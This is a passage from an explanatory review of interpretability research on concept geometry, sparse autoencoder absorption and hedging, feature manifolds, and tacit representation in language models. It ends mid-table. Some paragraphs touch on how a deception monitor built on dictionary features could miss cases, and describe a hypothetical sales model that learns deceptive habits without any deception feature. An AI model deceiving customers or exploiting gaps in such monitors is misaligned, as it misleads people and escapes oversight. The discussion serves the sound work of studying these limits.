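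I find this a convincing defence of the orthogonality result. I find the simplex result less convincing, because any four vectors that don't lie in a plane form a tetrahedron, and four vectors in 2,048 dimensions are very unlikely to lie in one. Park replies that the contribution was to define vectors with a length, and that words should cluster at the corners, though in practice they scatter somewhat. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) traces the geometry to which words appear together in text.

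### From child to parent inside the network

The work above covers only single-token words at the network's last step. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) studied the middle layers in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* and included names of several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth". They gave models prompts like "Osaka is part of" and used a linear map to approximate the computation that leads from the activation for the child (Osaka) to the activation for the parent (Japan), as others had done for facts about countries and capitals. Each level of each hierarchy had its own map. Running a map backwards gives a direction for each parent, and the predicted parent of a new child is the one whose direction matches best.

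The five hierarchies covered places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics. The researchers kept only facts the model got right, and tested the maps on branches left out of training. For places, they trained on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested on Asia and Africa. In Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, the predicted parent was correct in 52 per cent of cases for research topics, 93 per cent for organisations, and between those figures for the other three.

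They also tested whether the model uses these directions. For the prompt "Paris is part of", for example, one can subtract the direction for France and add the one for Germany. Across the five hierarchies, such edits made the new parent more likely than the old one in 35 to 67 per cent of cases. The edits can often fail even when the parent can be read accurately from the model. In a comparison on facts that all four models knew, reading accuracy for organisms in Qwen3 14B was 80 per cent, but the edits worked only 12 per cent of the time.

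These results support a looser version of the hierarchical account than the one in Park and colleagues' geometry. Information about parents occupies about 150 to 250 of several thousand dimensions. Each domain tends to have its own subspace, although the subspaces have similar internal structure, so there is no sign of one "broader than" direction that works for everything. The levels don't always agree either. For Llama, the method correctly placed the dolphin among the cetaceans but then placed it among the fish. If "cetacean" strictly contained "mammal" as one of its terms, this disagreement should happen only when the readings are noisy.

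### Why sparsity rewards absorption

Suppose the hierarchical account is exactly right and someone trains a sparse autoencoder on a model's activations. A well-known effect is feature splitting, where a "mathematics" feature in a small dictionary may become "algebra" and "geometry" features in a larger one. This needn't be a problem, because one can find the pieces and combine them.

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) identified a worse variant, called feature absorption. The broad feature still looks broad, but it stays inactive on some of the cases it appears to cover, and a narrower feature activates instead.

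To see why, let the direction for "animal" be (1, 0) and the refinement for "dog" (0, 1). A cow, which has no refinement of its own in this example, gives the activation (1, 0), and a dog gives (1, 1). Imagine 100 tokens, of which 20 are other animals and 5 are dogs. Two dictionaries can both rebuild every activation perfectly:

| | Separate dictionary | Absorbing dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the "dog" entry | (0, 1) | (0.71, 0.71) |
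| Active on a cow | animal | animal |
| Active on a dog | animal and dog | dog |
| Sum of strengths on a dog | 2 | 1.41 |
| Active features over 100 tokens | 30 | 25 |

The separate dictionary needs two active features to represent a dog, while the absorbing dictionary needs only one because its "dog" entry already contains "animal". Both reconstruct the input equally well, so the sparsity penalty favours the absorbing dictionary. Its encoder can switch "animal" off for dogs by taking the input's dot product with (1, −1), which gives 1 for a cow and 0 for a dog. The decoder's direction for "animal" is still (1, 0), so looking at that direction alone doesn't reveal that the feature is off for dogs.

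Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four artificial features in 50 dimensions. One was active on 25 per cent of inputs and the others on 5 per cent. When the features were independent, an SAE with four entries recovered all of them. The researchers then made one rare feature occur only alongside the common one, still on 5 per cent of inputs. The SAE's entry for the common feature now stayed off whenever that rare feature was present, and the rare feature's entry included some of the common direction. The two features that remained independent were unaffected. Only the hierarchy had changed, so absorption can't be evidence that a model's features are non-linear.

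### Testing absorption on first letters

A real model has no list of true features to compare with, so Chanin and colleagues chose a concept with indisputable labels, the first letter of a word. Gemma-2-2B can name the first letter of a token such as "dog", although it receives the token as one unit, not three letters. The researchers trained a linear probe for each letter, then found the SAE feature that best matched each probe. The SAEs came from the public collection Gemma Scope and had about 16,000 or 65,000 entries.

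None of these SAEs matched the probes. SAEs with few active features per token tended to have letter features that seldom fired wrongly but missed many cases. Those with many active features tended to have letter features that missed fewer cases but fired wrongly more often.

Feature 6510 in the third layer seemed to stand for "starts with S". It was active on most tokens that begin with S, but not on "short". Feature 1085 was active on variants of that word. Its direction had a cosine of 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of feature 6510's. However, it was about five times as strong on "short" as feature 6510 was on other words, so it contributed about as much of the "starts with S" direction.

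To test whether the model relied on that contribution, the researchers set feature 1085 to zero on "short", and the model's preference for the answer "S" over other letters fell sharply. After they removed the component along the probe's direction from feature 1085, setting the feature to zero no longer had a significant effect. The activation did contain the information about the letter, but in a feature that would be labelled "short".

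They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones and some they trained on two other models. Changing the size or sparsity of the SAE reduced absorption somewhat but didn't eliminate it. First letters are an unusually simple concept, and researchers can list every exception. Nobody has a complete list of cases to check for a concept such as deception, and a monitor that relied on the broad feature would miss any cases that narrower features had absorbed.

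### Is there a right level of detail?

Even if broad features split and narrow ones absorb their parent features, some dictionary size might still give the correct units. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) looked for such a size in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* by comparing SAEs of different sizes, mostly trained on GPT-2 Small, an early language model. The correct units would have to be complete, leaving nothing out, and atomic, meaning that no unit breaks down into others.

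One test of completeness added features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. Some made the reconstruction worse because the smaller dictionary already had a similar feature, whose contribution was then counted twice. Others improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had been incomplete. For example, a dictionary of 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure" that had no counterpart in a dictionary of 768.

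They tested atomicity in the experiment mentioned earlier, by training a second SAE, with 2,304 entries, on the feature directions of the first. The second SAE broke a feature for Albert Einstein into entries for scientists, famous people, Germany and words that start with a capital E, among others. To check that such breakdowns make sense, they gave a language model the descriptions of the entries and asked it to pick the original feature out of five. It was right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The second SAE's entries also resembled those of ordinary SAEs of similar size, which suggests that larger dictionaries contain combinations of features that smaller ones keep separate.

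Sparsity explains this too. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six entries is enough, but each coloured shape then needs two active features. With nine entries, one for each combination, "blue square" needs only one. A large enough dictionary has room for all nine.

These combinations don't form a tree, however. "Blue square" belongs under both "blue" and "square", and Einstein belongs under both scientists and Germans. So if models represent concepts as parents plus refinements, a concept may have several parents. Some of the variance that the second SAE left unexplained may be specific to Einstein, since "famous German scientist" also describes Max Planck. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single SAE size is right and that researchers should try several for each task.

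### Repairing the dictionary

A smaller dictionary can prevent absorption by leaving no room for "dog" to take over from "animal", but Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Feature Hedging* that it creates a different problem. If the dictionary for the same 100 tokens has only one entry, and that entry points along "animal", (1, 0), it rebuilds the 20 other animals perfectly but leaves a squared error of 1 on each of the 5 dogs, or 0.05 per token. Tilting the entry slightly towards dogs, to about (1, 0.24) before scaling to length one, reduces the error to about 0.038. The best single entry for "animal" is therefore partly a dog feature. They call this hedging, and an SAE they trained on the same set-up learned roughly this mixture.

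Absorption comes from the sparsity penalty and gets worse in larger dictionaries, while hedging comes from the reconstruction error and gets worse in smaller ones. Hedging can also occur without a hierarchy, when two features merely tend to appear together or apart. To measure hedging in language models, the researchers added 64 entries to a trained SAE, continued the training and checked how far the old directions had shifted along the new ones. Hedging was greatest in dictionaries of 4,096 entries or fewer, but it was still present at 65,536 entries.

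A Matryoshka SAE nests small dictionaries inside larger ones. In one version, the first 128 entries must rebuild the activation on their own, and so must the first 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768. Training reduces the sum of the five errors. This discourages absorption. For example, if the first 128 entries include "animal" but not "dog", switching "animal" off for dogs would leave the smallest dictionary unable to rebuild the activations for dogs. However, the inner dictionaries hedge because they are small.

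*Feature Hedging* proposes balancing the two errors so that they cancel. Absorption subtracts some "dog" from how the encoder detects "animal", and hedging adds some. In a toy hierarchy with one parent and three children, weighting the inner dictionary's error by 0.25 produced almost perfect features. In Gemma-2-2B, the researchers gave each dictionary 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one, so the smallest had about a third of the weight of the largest. This did better than ordinary and standard Matryoshka SAEs on several measures, including how well a single feature detects a concept. A test of how well unwanted concepts could be removed favoured weights closer to the standard Matryoshka design, and the researchers couldn't explain why. They also show that one weight can't always balance every family of features.

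Matching pursuit, an older algorithm for finding sparse sums, changes the encoder instead. It picks the feature whose direction has the largest dot product with the activation, subtracts that feature's contribution, and repeats this on the remainder until it has enough features. An ordinary encoder computes every feature from the same activation, so overlapping features interfere, as "cat" and "happy" did in the first section. If only "cat" is present, matching pursuit picks it and subtracts it, and nothing is left, so "happy" stays at zero. In a hierarchy, it can pick "animal" first and then search for the refinement in the remainder. Valérie Costa and others built an autoencoder on this principle in 2025 and report that it captures hierarchical features that standard SAEs miss.

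Choosing features one after another has drawbacks, though. If the dictionary already contains the absorbing "dog" entry, the algorithm picks it first, because its dot product is 1.41 against 1 for "animal", and "animal" stays inactive as before. The algorithm also can't always undo an early mistake. The first section used the features sidewalk (1, 0), tree (0, 1) and "sidewalktree" (0.6, 0.8). The activation (1, 1) is exactly a sidewalk plus a tree, but the algorithm picks "sidewalktree" first and leaves a remainder of (0.16, −0.12). No sum of these features with positive weights can remove the −0.12. Matching pursuit is also slower, since it needs one step per feature. Bricken and colleagues avoided this kind of stronger search because it might find features that the model can't access.

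### Do lost parent features return?

Peng and colleagues think such repairs may be less necessary than they seem. They prove that a dictionary too small for all the true features still recovers the most common ones, and recovers more as it grows, provided the number of active features is right. They also prove this for families of features in which a parent is active whenever one of its children is. So a parent feature that disappears as dictionaries grow should come back in still larger ones.

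Their example is a family of three concepts, "pet", "dog" and "cat". If the dictionary has one entry for the family, the best choice is mostly "pet" with a little "dog" and "cat", and it is active on every pet. With two entries, the best choices are "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", so no entry is active on all pets, a result called feature splitting. With three entries, each concept can have its own, and the general "pet" feature returns.

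They observed this in SAEs trained on an embedding model, which turns a whole text into a single vector. The table gives the share of examples on which the best-matching "starts with a" feature was active, for four two-letter beginnings:

| Dictionary size | ah | ab | ap | as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 2,048 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 131,072 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

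In the middle dictionary, the entry for "ab" included a good deal of "a", as the theory predicts. Across three hierarchies (word beginnings, places and species), detection was best at every level in dictionaries with 65,536 or 131,072 entries. The largest dictionary also contained chains such as "food", "potatoes" and "hash browns".

However, the dictionaries also differed in how many features they could use per text, with 32 for the smaller ones and 128 for the largest. When Peng and colleagues allowed the smaller ones 128 as well, the dip in the middle disappeared. They suggest that splitting may result mainly from allowing too few active features.

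*A is for Absorption* proves that hierarchies cause absorption, while Peng and colleagues prove that large dictionaries recover whole hierarchies. The two proofs start from different assumptions. In the toy model from *A is for Absorption*, every active feature has strength 1, so a single "dog" entry along (1, 1) can rebuild every dog. Peng and colleagues assume that the strengths of parent and child vary separately. If one text gives (1, 1) and another gives (1, 3), no single entry can rebuild both, so a second feature has to be active. They also fix the number of active features instead of using a penalty, so using one feature where two would do has no advantage unless that number is too small.

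Experiments are needed to show which assumptions fit a language model. Peng and colleagues predict that Anthropic's large SAEs penalise active features too heavily, and that the many similar features around the Golden Gate Bridge are mixtures with a shared San Francisco part. Such features should become less alike in a larger dictionary. In their own SAEs, the median cosine between directions for different beginnings with "a" fell from 0.144 to 0.008 as the dictionary grew from about 32,000 to 131,000 entries. But the prediction is hard to refute as it stands, because one can always blame a missing parent feature on a dictionary that is still too small or too sparse. So far they have tested it only on embedding models, and they suggest testing it next on the activations inside language models, where Chanin and colleagues found absorption.

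## The view that concepts are curved surfaces

The manifold account starts from concepts whose values come in an order or in degrees, such as days of the week, years, temperatures and colours. It holds that a model represents these values as points on a smooth curve or surface, where nearby points have similar meanings. The concept "day of the week" is then the whole curve, and a learned feature for Tuesday covers one piece of it. The curve places Tuesday next to Monday and far from Friday, which a tree of concepts doesn't record when it groups the seven days under "day".

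### Days and months on a circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, Engels, Liao and colleagues (2024) found such curves using ordinary sparse autoencoders. They grouped features that point in similar directions or are active on similar tokens, then rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, one group placed the days of the week in order around a circle, and another did the same for the months. GPT-2 also had a circle for the years of the twentieth century.

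A circle takes up two dimensions, and it can't be split into two ordinary features in either of the ways Engels and colleagues describe. A feature is separable if its coordinates are statistically independent after a suitable rotation, as latitude and longitude might be for place names. A circle is not separable, because knowing one coordinate narrows the other down to at most two values. A feature is a mixture if it combines features that never occur together, such as a separate direction for each language a token could be in. A circle is not a mixture, because most of its points need both coordinates. Real activations fit these definitions only roughly, so the researchers measure degrees of reducibility.

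To test whether models use the circles, the researchers gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral answered 31 of the 49 weekday questions correctly and Llama answered 29. Both did better on the 144 month questions, where Mistral answered 125 correctly and Llama answered 143. The researchers then replaced the point on the circle for the day in the prompt with the point for another day, and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation did. They also tried points inside and outside the circle, and found that a point's angle determines which day it represents in Mistral.

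GPT-2 has the circle too, but it got only 8 of the 49 weekday questions right, about as many as guessing would. A circle in a plot is therefore not enough to show that a model calculates with it. The circle may simply come from the training text. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* notes that "Monday" appears with "Sunday" and "Tuesday" more often than with other days. (Goodfire is an interpretability company, and its researchers did much of the work in this section.)

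### Counting characters

The most detailed case comes from *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), which studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts where lines end when it continues a text with a fixed line width. People do this by eye, but the model receives tokens rather than an image of the page. It tracks the number of characters in the current line, compares that with the line width and checks whether the next word will fit.

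Researchers averaged the model's activations at each character count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages form a twisting curve, and six dimensions account for 95 per cent of their variance. Ten features from a dictionary of 10 million cover this curve. For example, one is active between about 35 and 55 characters and another between 45 and 65, so their relative strengths show where in the overlap the count lies. A reconstruction from the ten features follows the curve closely, with slight kinks near each feature's direction.

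The model also uses the curve. In one prompt whose last line had 42 characters, the researchers replaced the activation with the average activation for other character counts. This changed whether the model broke the line, even when they altered only the six dimensions. Deleting those dimensions had a large effect only where the next token was a line break.

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) found similar curves in Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2, Qwen3 and Pythia. The curve was much less clear in GPT-2, which rarely predicts the line breaks correctly. The results differed from those for Haiku in that the count was easiest to read somewhat later in the network and, in Llama, three dimensions captured 97 per cent of the variance. T-Tech did not intervene on the models, so its results show that the curve is present but not that the models use it.

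The character count is also easy to read without knowing about the curve, since a linear probe on Haiku's activations explains 98.5 per cent of its variance. This raises the question of why a model would represent the count along a curve instead of a straight line.

### Why a bend is useful

Suppose a model represents "low", "medium" and "high" as the points 0, 1 and 2 on a straight line. A detector for "medium" that fires when the position times a weight w exceeds a threshold t needs w > t. To stay off for "low" it needs t ≥ 0, and to stay off for "high" it needs 2w ≤ t. But if w is greater than t and t isn't negative, 2w is also greater than t, so no threshold isolates the middle point.

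If the line is bent into an arc, with "low" at (0, 0), "medium" at (1, 1) and "high" at (2, 0), the threshold y > 0.5 picks out "medium" alone, and the x coordinate still gives the order. A linear probe can therefore work well on a curve, while the bend allows the next layer to respond to particular values. On a circle of seven days with radius one, projecting the days onto Tuesday's direction gives 1 for Tuesday, 0.62 for Monday and Wednesday, and less for the others. Any threshold between 0.62 and 1 isolates Tuesday.

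Gurnee and colleagues give two further reasons. One is that the model has to compare the character count with the line width, and its attention heads, which relate one token to another, make comparisons by taking dot products. If each quantity were a single number, the dot product would just multiply them, giving 1,400 both for 35 characters of a 40-character line, which is almost full, and for 20 characters of a 70-character line, which is not. On a circle, the dot product of two points depends only on the angle between them. The model can rotate one curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width, which makes the dot product large when the line is nearly full, whatever its width. The researchers found attention heads that do this, each with a different offset.

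The other reason is that the model must be able to tell nearby counts apart. If 150 counts were equally spaced along a ray from the origin, the vector for the last would be about 150 times as long as the vector for the first. Such long vectors cause problems for a language model, which rescales its activations at many points. On a curve that winds through several dimensions, the counts can be far enough apart while their vectors have similar lengths.

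### Steering along a curve

If a concept's values lie on a curve, a straight path between two of them passes through activations that the model doesn't normally produce. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such activations in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as what day comes four days after Monday, averaged the activations for each correct answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then replaced the model's activation with points between two days, taken either along this curve or along a straight line.

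Probability moved from each day to the next along the curve, but along the straight line it jumped between days that aren't neighbours. Near the middle of the line, an unrelated token was sometimes more likely than any single day. This can happen on a circle of radius one, because the midpoint of the line from Monday to Thursday is only 0.22 from the centre, where the signal for any day is weak. A flat circle doesn't explain the jumps, since the straight line would still pass Tuesday and Wednesday in order. A curve that bends through more than two dimensions might explain them.

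The curve also predicts which answers the model treats as similar. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a second curve to the model's output probabilities and measured the distance along it between each pair of answers. They compared these distances with two kinds of distance between activations. The table gives the correlations:

| Task | Distance along the activation curve | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
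| Days | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

The steering comparison slightly favors the curve over the straight line. The researchers fitted the curve through the average activations for Tuesday and Wednesday, so we would expect the model to name those days when given those activations. But they also ran the experiment in reverse, searching for activations that would make the outputs change in the natural order. The search didn't use the location of the activation curve, yet the path it found followed the curve's bends. This is better evidence that the curve's shape affects the model's outputs.

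Steering in a straight line can also change a property it was meant to preserve. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about a hundred numbers, the model's predictions for the next one had roughly the right mean and spread. The activations for different means formed a curve. When the researchers steered in a straight line from a mean of 300 towards 700, the predictions at the halfway point had a mean of 500 but were too spread out. Steering along the curve kept the spread much closer to the original.

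They also found that a linear probe trained to tell a mean of 300 from a mean of 350 became less accurate when tested on pairs of increasingly large means. A collection of probes, each trained on its own part of the curve, worked well. Curvature varies between concepts, so the benefit of following it should vary too. *Curveball Steering* (2026) reports that its non-linear method helps most where the curvature is high.

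### A sum of manifolds

None of this requires giving up the idea that activations are sums. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, propose a model they call an additive mixture of manifolds:

x = Σ fᵢ(mᵢ)

The sum runs over the few concepts present in the input. For each concept, mᵢ is a point on its manifold, such as Tuesday on the circle of days, and the function fᵢ maps that point into activation space.

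Suppose the days occupy the first two dimensions and temperature the third. Tuesday is (0.62, 0.78, 0) and warmth is (0, 0, 0.5), so a warm Tuesday is (0.62, 0.78, 0.5). A warm Wednesday is (−0.22, 0.97, 0.5). Moving around the circle doesn't change the temperature, and the two concepts add as they do in the linear account.

Values of the same concept don't add in this way. With Monday at (1, 0), the sum of Monday and Wednesday is (0.78, 0.97), which points exactly toward Tuesday. The formula therefore allows only one point from each manifold at a time.

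The linear account is the special case in which every manifold is a ray. A point on a ray is a direction multiplied by a strength, so the formula becomes the sparse autoencoder's sum of zᵢdᵢ. On the manifold account, some concepts need more than one direction, but claim (a) holds if a "feature" can have several dimensions. Olah would still call many such features linear, as the section on directions explained. Bhalla and colleagues use the formula to work out what an SAE would do if real networks fit it exactly, without asserting that they do.

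### Three ways to cover a curve

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways an SAE can represent a curve using only straight directions. In compact capture, a small group of features spans the space containing the manifold, and the same group rebuilds every point on it. A circle needs only two features, since it lies in a plane. In shattering, each feature covers its own region of the manifold, with little overlap. In dilution, several features are active at each point and the set changes gradually along the curve, so the total number of features is much larger than the number of dimensions. Shattering and dilution are both forms of tiling.

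| | Compact capture | Shattering | Dilution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features for the circle of days | about 2 | many | many |
| Active on Tuesday | the same ones as on any other day | one for Tuesday | several, some of them shared with Monday or Wednesday |
| Do the features occur together? | yes | rarely | some pairs do, others don't |

The sparsity penalty favors tiling in SAEs, much as it favored "dog" absorbing "animal", because a single feature pointing straight at a spot on the curve usually needs less total strength than a combination of features.

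Bhalla and colleagues first used artificial activations to test which of these patterns SAEs learn. They placed 48 known manifolds in a 128-dimensional space, with six versions each of eight shapes, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips. Each activation was the sum of points on four of these manifolds, plus a tiny amount of noise. They trained SAEs with 512 features and varied the number allowed to be active at once from 3 to 25. The SAEs shattered the manifolds when few features were active, captured them when an intermediate number were active, and diluted them when many were active.

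They report that capture was best with about four active features. This is surprisingly few, because four of these shapes together span about ten dimensions on average, so capturing all of them should take about ten features. The method they used to group features, described below, worked best with between 8 and 16 active, which is closer to that figure. The test was also rather easy, because all 48 shapes need only 126 dimensions in total and the space has room for them without overlap. A language model is probably much more crowded.

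The researchers then varied one concept at a time in short texts, such as "Today it's 70 degrees Fahrenheit outside", and examined the shape of the activations in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. Days formed a circle, years a helix, and colours a bowl-shaped surface with hue running around it. They classify temperature and age as lines, so not every ordered concept is clearly curved. Moving the activations step by step from one value's average to the next changed the model's outputs smoothly. For temperature, the researchers tracked words from "freezing" to "burning".

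They trained five types of SAE on this layer, including the standard design and Matryoshka SAEs, with 32,768 or 65,536 features. They analysed those that explained more than 85 per cent of the variance in the activations. For each manifold, they chose the most useful features one at a time and measured how well these reconstructed it. If an SAE had captured the circle of days, the reconstruction would stop improving after about two features. Averaged over manifolds and types of SAE, the reconstruction kept improving well after the number of features passed the number of dimensions the manifold occupies. They conclude that current SAEs dilute manifolds.

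Individual features look sensible but incomplete. For calendar years, many SAEs had some features that track the last digit, and so activate every ten years, and others that track the decade. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* describes a feature labelled "Cold weather and its effects" at one end of the temperature manifold and one for extreme heat at the other. A reader would not learn from either label that the model has a temperature scale.

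Different SAEs also divided the manifolds differently. Their individual features matched poorly, but their features taken together gave similar coordinates for inputs from one manifold. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that dictionaries are unstable partly because two SAEs can divide the same curve into different pieces and so have different features.

### Which features belong together?

If a concept is spread over many features, researchers have to work out which ones. Comparing the features' directions is unreliable, because features at opposite ends of a curve may point in quite different directions. Counting how often two features are active together is also misleading, because a feature that is active on almost every input will be active alongside every other feature.

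Bhalla and colleagues use an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. It records only whether each feature is active (sᵢ = 1) or not (sᵢ = −1), and gives each pattern of activity a probability proportional to

exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

The number hᵢ accounts for how common feature i is. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures how strongly features i and j attract or exclude each other once the model has taken everything else into account. With only two features, it can be calculated by hand:

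J = ¼ ln [(both active × neither active) / (only first active × only second active)]

Suppose two features are each active on 100 of 1,000 inputs. If they are active together on 10 inputs, as expected by chance, J is 0. If they are active together on 90, J is about 1.67, and if on only 1, about −0.63. With more than two features, fitting the model also discounts pairs of features that are active together only because of a third.

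A strongly negative coupling can be a sign that two features belong together. The features for Monday and Tuesday exclude each other because they cover different parts of one circle. A feature for Monday and one for French text may be unrelated, in which case their coupling is near zero. The method therefore groups features by the size of the coupling, regardless of sign. Within a group, mostly positive couplings indicate capture, mostly negative couplings indicate shattering, and a mixture indicates dilution. Features can exclude each other for other reasons, so the researchers also check that each group has a low-dimensional structure.

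They tested this on three features each for colours, days and temperature. The Ising couplings separated the three concepts well, as did a simpler measure of how often one feature is active when another is, but the similarity of the features' directions did not. The test covered only nine features, and Engels and colleagues had some success using directions to look for circles.

Without any concept labels, the method then found groups for temperature, colours and political bias in one of the Llama SAEs. It also found a manifold that no one had been looking for, which represents uncertainty in scientific writing. Positions on this manifold reflect the degree of measurement error and imprecision. The finding suggests that manifolds aren't limited to calendars and numbers. The steering experiments covered only temperature, age, years, colours and days, so it is still unknown whether Llama uses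 its uncertainty manifold.

### Can manifolds use up a dictionary?

Tiling might also prevent an SAE from learning other concepts. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) treat training as allocating a limited number of dictionary entries. A feature that is simply present or absent needs only one entry, but an SAE can keep adding entries for a manifold because smaller tiles fit the curve slightly better.

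For example, suppose a manifold is present in one input out of ten, and one more tile would reduce the loss (error plus sparsity penalty) by 0.01 on each of those inputs. The average reduction is 0.001 per input. An entry for a new concept that is present in one input out of 10,000 might reduce the loss by 1 each time the concept occurs, but the average reduction is only 0.0001 per input. Training would add the extra tile instead, even though the new concept might matter far more to a person.

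To describe this in general, they assume that the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^−(1+α), and that the loss on a feature with n entries is proportional to n^−β. If β is smaller than α, the number of features that a dictionary with N entries discovers grows only as

N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, a dictionary ten times as large would find only about 5.4 times as many features. In one simulation, the most common feature was a manifold and all the others were either present or absent. A dictionary with 100 million entries found only 3 million features, and nearly all the remaining entries represented the manifold.

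Whether this happens in practice depends on the shape of real manifolds. In toy experiments on spheres of six to eight dimensions, where every point was the same distance from the centre, the SAE kept improving as it used more entries, up to at least 10,000. When Michaud and colleagues let the distance vary, as it would if a concept could be more or less intense, the improvement stopped at about 2d entries, where d is the number of dimensions the manifold occupies. The SAE then seemed to use two entries per axis, one for each direction, because strengths can't be negative. They consider this case more realistic and call it probably the strongest argument against the problem occurring in practice.

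The later results from Llama make it less reassuring. If varying intensity reliably led SAEs to such a compact solution, Bhalla and colleagues should have found something close to capture, but they found dilution. Their finding doesn't show that dilution makes Llama's SAEs miss rare concepts. Michaud and colleagues also searched public SAEs trained on the language model Gemma 2 for the crowding that fine tiling should produce. Few features had a neighbour pointing in almost the same direction. In one SAE, each of the closest pairs included a feature that was never active.

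### How general is the account?

Bhalla and colleagues acknowledge that the word "manifold" is "partly convention" and "partly hope". In their experiments, it means a low-dimensional, curved structure on which activations appear to lie. Their theory requires surfaces that are smooth in the strict mathematical sense, but no one has established that real activations form them. For example, seven clusters in a ring are consistent with either a smooth circle or seven separate points that have a cyclic order.

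The choice of examples may make the account look more general than it is. Days, months, letters and character counts have an obvious order, so researchers can collect examples of every value and fit a curve through them. Engels and colleagues searched more widely and found few other interpretable features with several dimensions. They couldn't tell whether such features are rare or their method had missed them. It also isn't clear what coordinates a concept like deception would have. Gurnee and colleagues warn that finding the right coordinates takes a lot of researchers' time even for a simple count, and becomes difficult for more complex concepts.

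Recovering manifolds from an existing dictionary doesn't yet solve this problem. Bhalla and colleagues call such recovery "possible but unreliable" because many features respond to parts of several concepts, which blurs the pattern of which features occur together. Automatic labels may not help either, as T-Tech found that they often missed the role of counting features. Bhalla and colleagues regard grouping features after training as a workaround until there are dictionaries whose basic units are geometric objects. Block-sparse featurizers are meant to provide such dictionaries by learning small groups of directions together.

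## The view that learned dictionaries use the wrong units

Block-sparse featurizers would change the shape of a dictionary's entries, but researchers who use them still assume that they can break activations into learned parts and find concepts among them. That assumption could be wrong in several ways. A model might deceive people without having any feature that stands for deception. A concept might depend on relations between features, which a list of active features leaves out. The model's own neurons might be better units than any features a second network learns. Sentences might also describe an activation better than any list of features does.

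### Behaviour without a matching feature

Lewis Smith, who separated the strong version of the linear hypothesis from the weak one, doubts the strong version because a network may be able to act on something without explicitly representing it. Smith draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that some representation has to be tacit. A system represents something explicitly if some part of it stands for that thing, as a spreadsheet cell can stand for a price, and tacitly if it merely behaves appropriately. A chess player may picture the board, but they still have to choose a move, and picturing a second board would only repeat the problem. Eventually some mechanism has to produce a move without consulting another representation.

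Smith's example is AlphaZero, a chess program that searches through possible continuations. In a small example, move A allows two replies, leading to positions worth 3 and 5 to the program, and move B allows two replies, leading to positions worth 1 and 9. The opponent will pick the worse one for the program, so A is worth 3, B is worth 1, and the program plays A. A commentator might explain that B exposes the queen. The program stores the 3 and the 1, but no part of it has to represent the commentator's reason. Smith would be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search inside a language model, and uses the example only to show that tacit knowledge is possible.

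Goals and deception could work the same way. A bacterium has many separate behaviours that together help it reproduce, but no part of it represents that goal. Similarly, a model trained to sell used cars might learn to describe good points at length, answer questions about faults with other questions, and change the subject when a customer mentions accidents. Customers would call it deceptive, but it would need features only for good points, faults and accidents, so even a very large dictionary might have no entry for deception.

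A weighted sum of feature activations, as in claim (c), might still detect the conversations in which this model shows these three habits, though it would miss a fourth habit that nobody had thought of. Smith's argument is therefore a stronger objection to listing all of a model's features and checking that each is safe than to using dictionaries to find examples of bad behaviour. Smith, who was working on SAEs at Google DeepMind at the time, accepts that many concepts have directions.

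Even when a feature exists, it may explain less than its label suggests. A feature labelled "Arabic text" doesn't show whether the model only recognises the alphabet or also responds to grammar. Another feature might count how many times the model has repeated a step in a calculation. People name features by looking at the texts that activate them, and in this case those texts might have nothing in common, even though the feature's role would be precise.

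The argument is hard to test because a search for a deception feature could fail if the feature doesn't exist, if the dictionary is too small, or if people don't recognise the feature. A convincing case would be a mechanism in a trained model that has a clear function but that no set of directions describes. The circles for days and months don't clearly qualify, because they can fit Olah's definition of a linear feature.

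### Who bites whom

A sum does not depend on the order of its terms. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, point out that if an activation is just the sum of the features present, a duck on a capybara and a capybara on a duck produce the same activation. The same is true of "dog bites man" and "man bites dog." Let "dog" be (1, 0, 0, 0) and "man" be (0, 1, 0, 0). "Bites" adds the same vector to both sentences, so we can ignore it. Both sums are then (1, 1, 0, 0), and no probe, however complicated, can tell the sentences apart. Language models do distinguish such sentences, so they must store more than a plain sum.

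One way to do this is matrix binding. The model uses one matrix, A, for the biter and another, B, for the victim, and stores

r = Ax + By

where x is the vector for the biter and y the vector for the victim. For example, let A leave a vector unchanged and let B swap its first two entries with its last two:

| Sentence | Plain sum | Ax + By |
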